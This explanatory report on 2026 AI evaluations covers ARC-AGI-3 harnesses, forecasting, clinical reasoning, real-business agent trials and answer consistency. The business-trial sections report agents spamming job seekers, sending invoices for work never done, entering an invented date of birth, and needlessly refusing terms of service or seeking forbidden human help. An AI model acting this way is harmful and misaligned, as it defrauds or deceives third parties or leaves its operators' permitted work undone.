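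With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly matters. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7%, far above its best result in the standard harness. That setting should produce little or no hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the adapter's benefit probably comes from keeping a fuller history of the game.

In the standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little. ARC Prize doesn't explain why. A model with no private reasoning may put more of its thinking into the notes, which are kept, while a model with a little reasoning may do that thinking in private and then lose the result.

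OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the 99.9%. Many people compare this with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW acknowledges that it made the same mistake and points out that the fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. That is still an eightfold rise in two months.

### Which condition is closer to a person

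A person playing one of these games remembers their plan from one key press to the next. The adapter gives a model something similar, whereas a model in the standard harness is more like a person who forgets their train of thought after every move and has to rely on a notebook.

The test conditions for people and models differ in other ways. ARC Prize's human testers had no notepad, while even the standard harness gives models one. A model also reads each grid as text and can keep exact copies of earlier grids in its context window, while a person sees each grid as a picture and remembers earlier ones only roughly.

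ARC Prize still has good reasons to keep the standard harness. It gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what to write down. ARC Prize now also reports results with the adapter, which are closer to what a customer gets because the model runs with the features its developer designed for it.

The choice of harness affects the ranking as well as the scores. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the standard harness, but GPT-6.2 has the higher score in ARC Prize's *Results*. Gemini 4 Argon scored 48 points lower in the standard harness than with the adapter. The models seem to differ more in how well they give themselves the information they need for the next move than in how well they can play.

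A third kind of harness is further from the conditions humans were tested under. PRO-LONG lets a model write and run programs as it plays. In tu93, a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat, predict the guards' patrols and check its predictions against the game. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of a model and its tools. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, uses a similar design. It keeps the whole history in a log outside the context window, and the model retrieves only the parts it needs.

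### Shorthand, moves and money

In the games, Astra wrote its notes in a compressed notation that it invented as it played. One plan, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", lists, in order, changes to two coloured mechanisms. Other notes tied each operation to the place on the screen that triggered it, or recorded the turn number, the player's position and which way it faced. With such notes, a player doesn't have to work out the game again. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes how Claude Opus 5 had already done this in July, when it translated games into algebra, including equations for reflections.

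With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline leaves out people who failed the level, so Astra beat the typical successful player. Leading models that understand a game usually play it about as efficiently as people do, although ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more moves even when it eventually won. Their efficiency suggests that most of the low scores earlier in the year came from failing to understand the games.

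Counting only actions favours a player that thinks at length before each move. The human testers earned a bonus for finishing a game, not for saving moves, so pressing a key to see what happened often made sense. Astra could produce thousands of tokens of reasoning before pressing a key.

Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, and its best run in the standard harness cost about $475 a game. ARC Prize now puts the fee for human participants at $115 for a session of about nine games, or $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one finished. People finished 42% of their attempts on the public games, so a finished game cost about $35, roughly a tenth of the cost per game of Astra's best run.

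The foundation also calculates that the energy a player's brain uses in a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. The fee paid to a person is a fairer comparison with Astra's $342 than this figure, because the price of using a model also covers chips, buildings, staff and profit.

### Open systems on one graphics card

ARC Prize's annual Kaggle contest has stricter rules that require entries to run on limited hardware with no internet access, which excludes the big commercial models. The best entries still scored well above what any commercial model had scored in the spring.

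ARC Prize awarded its first interim prizes for the leading open systems as of 30 June. The winner, The Duck, from Tufa Labs, treats each game as a programming problem. A 27-billion-parameter model writes and runs short pieces of Python, takes an action, looks at the result and continues. It can view the board as an image or as text, or zoom in on one region. When its context window fills up, the harness drops the oldest messages. Tufa Labs found that hand-written tools made the system worse, and credited the system's gains to better models and the use of images.

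The second system, Reki, shows pictures of recent frames to a model of similar size. The model describes what changed, makes a short plan and chooses the next one to four actions. About every ten steps, it updates a summary of what it has learned. A separate set of rules gives priority to clicks on small, rare-coloured shapes that look like buttons, and stops clicks on any type of object that never responds. The third system, forge, works in much the same way. It can also generate several candidate moves and pick between them, but its best run had all of these extra features turned off.

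Later systems relied more on written records. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that tests theories about a game a few actions at a time. It saves confirmed rules, rejected theories and reusable programs in files, so they remain available when the context window is full. The system uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit on a single graphics card. It does not change the model's weights in response to the test games, although one version switches after six hours to weights further trained by reinforcement learning. The best submission scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard in nine hours, which Frieder attributes to many small improvements.

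Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56% in the final results on 4 December. In the separate ARC-AGI-2 contest, Yi-Chia Chen's entry solved 91.25% of the private puzzles. The winning score a year earlier was 24.03%.

### Do models need knowledge and checkable feedback?

In January 2026, *ARC Prize 2025* said that AI could reliably automate a kind of task under two conditions: the training data had to contain enough knowledge of the subject, and the task had to provide feedback that a system could check. It described human reasoning as "not similarly bound to knowledge".

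ARC-AGI-2 meets the feedback condition because a model can propose a rule, test it on the example grids and revise it until it fits them all. A harness from the company Poetiq automated this cycle and raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, though the cost rose from $0.81 to $31 a puzzle. ARC-AGI-3 also provides feedback, because the grid responds to each action and a new level appears when the player succeeds. The rise in scores therefore doesn't show whether models have improved at tasks where nobody can check the answer.

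Whether the results contradict the knowledge condition depends on what counts as enough knowledge. If a model must know the rules of the particular game, Astra's near-perfect score on games that ARC Prize had kept private would refute the condition, unless the games had leaked. If general knowledge of video games, geometry and programming is enough, the results fit the condition, but it then rules out very little. The May errors show that models did use knowledge of other games, and that this often hurt their performance.

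Some systems with almost no knowledge can also solve unfamiliar puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* describes CompressARC, a network with 76,000 parameters that starts from random weights and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. It solved 20% of one set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents AlexNot, which has no neural network. It uses built-in detectors for basic patterns to guide a search for short programs that reproduce the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, with about 30 seconds of computing per puzzle. So a system can reason about new puzzles without having read vast amounts of text. But these scores are low, and neither system is a language model, so the results don't show that language models can reason well where they lack knowledge.

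The January report also described machines capable of "highly efficient adaptation to produce paradigm-shifting innovation" as science fiction. By September, Astra was adapting to new games in about half as many moves as people needed. The claim about innovation is also out of date. Faisal reports that in December ARC Prize itself pointed to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. Mathematics does meet both of the January report's conditions, because its literature is enormous and a program can check a proof.

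### Did practice on similar games explain the rise?

Developers had many games to practise on. ARC Prize had published 25, and by 1 May people and programs had played the ARC-AGI-3 games more than a million times. A company could also have a model invent similar games, as the foundation suspects some did with the earlier puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* warned that a private test offers less protection when its tasks closely resemble the public ones, because a model can learn the type of task without seeing the answers.

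Consistent with this suspicion, TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on a broad index of abilities from Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced. A large gain in the general ability to learn should arguably have raised that score too. However, the index mostly measures other things, and Astra did improve on long office tasks and made fewer factual errors.

The harness results suggest that practice isn't the whole explanation. Sol's score nearly tripled on the same games when only the settings changed, and Astra gained 37 points in the same way. The models' weights stayed the same, so extra training can't explain these gains. The private games also differ from the public ones by design. The developer of forge found that results on the public games predicted leaderboard results poorly, which suggests that practising on those 25 games would be of limited help.

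None of this explains the jump from 7.8% to 62.7% between Sol and Astra, which happened within the standard harness. Practice on similar games could account for much of it, as could better reasoning or note-taking. In its announcement, OpenAI credits advances in several kinds of training, including reinforcement learning, which may or may not have involved such games. To measure the effect of practice, a developer could train two copies of a model, one with practice games and one without, and compare their scores on the private set. A new set of games built around different ideas would be a cheaper test, since a model that had only learned the style of ARC-AGI-3 should do worse on them.

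### Why ARC Prize does not call this AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It said when it launched ARC-AGI-3, and again in September, that a perfect score would not prove that a system had reached this level. The games have a narrow format, fixed goals and rules that never involve chance, while real situations are messier and often have no clear end. According to TNW, ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

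Under another of the foundation's standards, which Chollet proposed in December 2024, AGI will have arrived when nobody can come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By this standard, a near-perfect score on one test proves little if its designers can produce another that models fail. One weakness is that designers can fail to think of such a task even when one exists.

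ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will target what the organisers call the invention gap, with tasks that require new ideas. In September the foundation also mentioned AI systems' ability to improve themselves as a possible subject. Invention will be harder to score than the games, where a level is either complete or not. It may also be hard to find inventive tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for models, since a model has already helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

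## Judgement outside games and puzzles

Judgement means choosing well when information is incomplete and no rule settles the answer. In the ARC-AGI-3 games that models mastered in 2026, the player can see when a level is complete, but many decisions at work have no such signal. The evidence on models' judgement outside games is mixed. The best AI forecasters are now about as good as human experts, but all 15 businesses that three leading models ran in late 2026 lost money. Some failures that look like poor judgement have other causes, such as lost memories, misread images or a lack of permission to act.

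### Why judgement is harder to score than a puzzle

A good decision can turn out badly. A forecaster who gives rain a 90% chance has not necessarily made a mistake if the day stays dry. An evaluator therefore needs the outcomes of many decisions to tell skill from luck.

Experts also disagree, which can leave an evaluator without an agreed correct answer. In *Widely Available Large Language Models Are Not a Reliable Source*, three trainee doctors and three shoulder specialists chose treatments for 40 invented patients with a dislocated shoulder. All six doctors agreed on only six patients, and the three specialists agreed on 13. ChatGPT matched the doctors on five of the six unanimous cases, but the other 34 had no unanimous answer to grade it against.

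Even a clearly bad result may not come from bad judgement. A café manager who orders too much bread may have forgotten an earlier order, misread the stock count or lacked the authority to cancel a delivery. An evaluator can check by supplying the order record, the correct count or the authority to cancel, and then running the test again. If the manager still orders too much, poor judgement is the more likely cause. Few trials of AI systems include such a rerun, so the cause of a failure is often uncertain.

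### New mathematics

Mathematics avoids most of these problems because a proof can be both new and checkable. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven.

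The three withdrawn manuscripts contained a sign error. About 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A model cannot produce a new result by repeating an answer from its training data, although it may combine known methods. The release therefore shows that models can do more than recall known results.

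Solving these problems does not test judgement under incomplete information, because each came with a precise statement and nobody had to act before the proof was ready. Failing at ten problems for every one that moved forward wasted only computing time, whereas a doctor or an air traffic controller can't choose afterwards which decisions to count. People also supplied the problems, and deciding which questions deserve attention takes judgement too.

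### Forecasting against experts

Forecasters have to give a probability that an event will happen by a certain date, before anyone knows the outcome. The evaluator then squares the gap between forecast and outcome, the same penalty that Damani's group used to train models. The average of these squares is the Brier score, and lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

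In a summer 2026 contest on the forecasting website Metaculus, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time. The professionals had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

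The best individual people were still ahead of the bots. When Metaculus ranked everyone separately, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine the season before. Many bots were much weaker than the leaders, and a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that in another Metaculus contest, a bot held first place on 20 August and bots filled half of the top ten. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions.

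ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reports a Brier score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). The median forecast from members of the public had already fallen behind AI systems, dropping from second place to 22nd in a year.

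In July 2026 the institute announced that several systems had probably matched the superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). The leading system, from Cassi AI, divides each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from data series such as share prices, where a computer's ability to look up past figures helps. The other half come from prediction markets and similar websites, and often concern one-off events. Cassi's system was the first to rank above superforecasters on the market questions.

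The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, and the institute uses statistics to compare them with systems that later answered different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares the systems with a two-year-old result, not with superforecasters competing now. Good Judgment sells superforecasting services and so has an interest in the answer, but the institute also acknowledges that the comparison grows less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

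Another difficulty is that forecasters can see what other people think. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, points out that ForecastBench supplies the market's price with each market question. If a contract pays a dollar when an event happens, a price of 36 cents amounts to a forecast of about 36%. Dominus calculated the score someone would get by copying the market's prices, on the benchmark's scale from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

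| Forecaster | Score on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Always answers 50% | 50 |
| The institute's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Without the price, the institute's test models did barely better than always answering 50%. They lacked the search tools that competing systems can use, so this result understates what AI can do without the price. But of 527 entries that Dominus analysed, 442 did significantly worse than the price they could have copied. Only Cassi and the superforecasters seemed to improve on it, and even their advantage disappears after correcting for the number of entries tested. The superforecasters also saw the price, so they were not at a disadvantage. A system that matches them on these questions is partly relying on the judgement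 of the people who set the price.

The Metaculus contest is better evidence of how humans and machines compare now, because its human forecasts are recent. Together, the two tests support the claim that the best systems forecast about as well as expert forecasters. They don't show that a system can decide what to do about a forecast.

### Changing a diagnosis when new facts arrive

Doctors often have to revise an opinion before they have all the facts. A script concordance test measures this skill with a short case, a possible diagnosis or treatment, and one new piece of information. For example, a doctor suspects that a patient with chest pain has a blood clot in the lung, then learns that the patient has just returned from a long flight. The test-taker says whether the clot is now more or less likely, and by how much.

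Graders compare the answer with those of a panel of experts and give partial credit when the experts disagree. Suppose six of ten experts choose "somewhat more likely", three choose "much more likely" and one chooses "no change". In the usual scoring method, "somewhat more likely" earns 1 point, "much more likely" earns 0.5 (3/6) and "no change" earns about 0.17 (1/6).

In 2025 McCoy and colleagues tested language models on 750 such questions from ten international datasets (PCMED Project, *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*). The models did better than medical students but worse than trainee and senior doctors (Pittman, *Teaching AI to Think Like a Clinician*). AusDoc's *AI can’t beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* attributes the gap to overconfidence. According to ICT&health's *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success*, the models gave too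 much weight to trivial details and failed to change their conclusions when the facts changed, and some methods of making them more helpful also made them more overconfident.

Reasoning for longer before answering did not always help. In an early version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o, although it was stronger on other medical tests. This may reflect how the models used the scale as well as how they judged the cases. A model that often chooses "much more likely" when most experts choose "somewhat more likely" loses points even if it always picks the right direction. A test-taker also loses points for giving a correct answer when the panel is wrong.

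Later studies have reached different conclusions. In April 2026, researchers at Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group, reported testing 21 models on 29 standard cases, according to Medical Economics. With complete information, the models named the right diagnosis more than 90% of the time. Early in a case, when little information was available, they failed more than 80% of the time to give an appropriate list of conditions that could explain the symptoms.

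OpenAI's o1 did much better in a study published in *Science*. On 143 difficult published cases, its list of possible diagnoses included the correct one 78.3% of the time and put it first 52% of the time, according to epocrates, a medical information service. The model also outperformed physicians on several other tasks, including some with real emergency patients.

The two studies' results probably differ partly because their tasks differed. A list can include the correct diagnosis and still omit other conditions that a careful doctor would want to rule out. The hospital group also switched off reasoning and web search where it could, while o1 reasons before it answers. The hospital group's highest-scoring models, GPT-5 and Grok 4, date from 2025, and o1 is older, so neither study shows how the leading models of December 2026 would perform.

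Doctors' judgement also varies a great deal. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians sorted 30 invented patients into three levels of heart risk. Their agreement with the reference answers ranged from 0.15 to 0.93, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect. Five of the eleven models matched or beat the clinicians' combined figure of 0.52. But some models, unlike any of the clinicians, placed a patient two levels away from the right one, such as low risk instead of the highest. These larger errors are more likely to harm a patient, but an average can hide them.

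### Running a real business

Running a business requires many decisions without a known right answer, such as what to sell and how much to spend on advertising. In its test *Make Me a Million-Bench*, the research company Andon Labs had three leading models start five real businesses each, with $1,000 per business. The agents had bank accounts, web hosting and email, and could start other agents, but they had to deliver within 24 hours and could not send unsolicited messages (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). The businesses opened on 30 November 2026.

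All 15 lost money. The losses in the table come from the results for each business in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

Andon Labs ranked the models by profit, and Astra won by losing the least, without selling anything. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), its agents had concluded that doing nothing would be the most profitable strategy, but they based this more on pessimism than on data. Ranking by profit alone therefore rewarded a choice that the evidence at the time may not have justified.

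Claude's products included permit reports for builders and printed funeral programmes, and its sales came to $698. According to Faisal, 1.7% of the clicks on its sites led to a purchase, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, the same clicks would have produced about 26 sales instead of 11. At Claude's average price, the extra sales would have brought in roughly $940, just short of the $1,013 that its five businesses lost. Advertising was therefore not hopeless, although filling the extra orders would also have cost money.

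The trial had no human entrants, and 77 hours is a very short time to make a new company profitable. Many people would surely have lost money too. The 4% figure probably comes from established shops, which already have reviews and returning customers. The losses also exclude the cost of running the models.

Some of Astra's caution was about permission more than commercial judgement. It refused to accept websites' terms of service for a business, and it asked for human help 21 times although the rules allowed none. Gemini completed some of the tasks that the other models tried to pass to a person, but it twice entered an invented date of birth on a form. Claude refused to enter one because it would be false. Gemini's willingness to act did not make it better at business, and entering false dates was a failure of judgement, though not a commercial one.

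Earlier trials were worse. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes how GPT-5.6 Sol ran a small phone app business for 24 hours in July 2026. It gained five users and no revenue, and its balance fell from $350 to $250.50. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each got $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. None earned anything in 72 hours, and most spent much of that time inactive by choice, one of them for over 40 hours in a row. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. After email providers blocked Qwen 3.8, it sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 of work it had not done, which the company then voided. Nobody had hidden the relevant facts from Qwen or taken away its tools, so poor judgement is a more natural explanation here than in many other cases.

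A café in Stockholm is a less certain example. In April 2026, Andon Labs put Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, in charge of the café's ordering and staff. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that by mid-May Mona had spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and made $5,700 in sales. Mona secured permits and found suppliers, but it also bought 3,000 rubber gloves and sometimes ordered too much bread or none.

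Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs thought that the agent, Mona, had forgotten old orders because they had dropped out of its context window. If so, the repeated orders were a failure of memory. Forgetting explains less well why Mona bought canned tomatoes, which no dish on the menu used. Running the café again with the menu and a list of all past orders always in the context window would help to separate forgetting from poor judgement.

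Models do better in simulated shops. GPT-6 Astra finished a simulated year of running vending machines with an average of $15,515, according to Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*. The agent has the full simulated year to learn what sells, and a program decides how customers behave. The difference from the 77-hour trial may be due as much to time and advertising costs as to judgement, but it is a reason not to treat a high simulation score as proof that a model can run a real shop.

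### Driverless cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service.

Waymo explained the failure that month in *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. A car sometimes sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that its plan is safe. With so many lights out at once, these requests formed a queue, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

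The cars had a suitable rule for each junction, so the problem was mainly that they requested confirmation before proceeding. This is sensible when one traffic light fails, but not when a whole district loses power and hundreds of cars may send requests at the same time. Waymo's engineers had designed the system for the smaller event. Waymo then gave the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed with fewer checks.

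Human drivers in California must also treat a traffic light that is out as a four-way stop. Waymo's account has no figures for how many did so that day or how long they took, so it can't show whether the taxis did worse overall. A person who is unsure can follow the car ahead or pull over, without waiting for a remote worker. But people can also drive straight through, which is more dangerous than stopping. A fair comparison would count both dangerous crossings and delays, for people and taxis at the same junctions.

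### Easy questions, asked again

Someone with good judgement should not change a decision because of a detail that doesn't matter. Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests a simpler version of this, using questions that have right answers. It has 136 groups of four questions. The questions in a group need the same skill but differ in details such as names, order or layout. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

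Eighteen models each answered every question six times without tools. The strictest score estimates how often a model would get all four questions in a group right four times each.

| Model | One answer correct | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

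If Astra's errors fell at random, it would get all 16 right only about 70% of the time. Its actual score is much higher because it tends to fail the same few questions every time. Someone who uses Astra could learn to avoid those questions, which wouldn't be possible if its errors were random. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

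Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to misreading an image, such as miscounting objects or mistaking where an arrow points, rather than to poor judgement. With more time to reason, Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision questions. Safety filters also blocked some answers. Without these refusals, Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4% instead of 63.0%.

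About 8% of the wrong answers were closer to poor judgement. In these, the model answered a familiar version of the question and ignored a changed detail, or accepted a false statement in the question. People made similar mistakes. Three of the four people who tried a question about an event that never happened named a real treaty.

People got 90.8% of answers right on the original question from each group, and 12 of the 18 models did better on a single attempt. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier model had failed, which makes models look worse, and dropped any question that fewer than three of four people had solved, which makes people look better. Before they dropped those questions, people got only 80.3% of answers right. People did best on pictures and worst on logic and mathematics, the reverse of the models.

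Nobody tested how often people would get all 16 answers right. With a success rate of 90.8%, they would do so only about 21% of the time if their errors fell at random, but close to 91% of the time if they always failed the same questions. The true figure is probably somewhere in between. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), people who got everyday reasoning questions wrong were only moderately consistent in their answers when they saw the same questions again. One question asked where Chicago would be for someone who had been facing it and then turned right. To compare people with the models on reliability, Kelly and colleagues would need to give the same people all four versions of each question several times.
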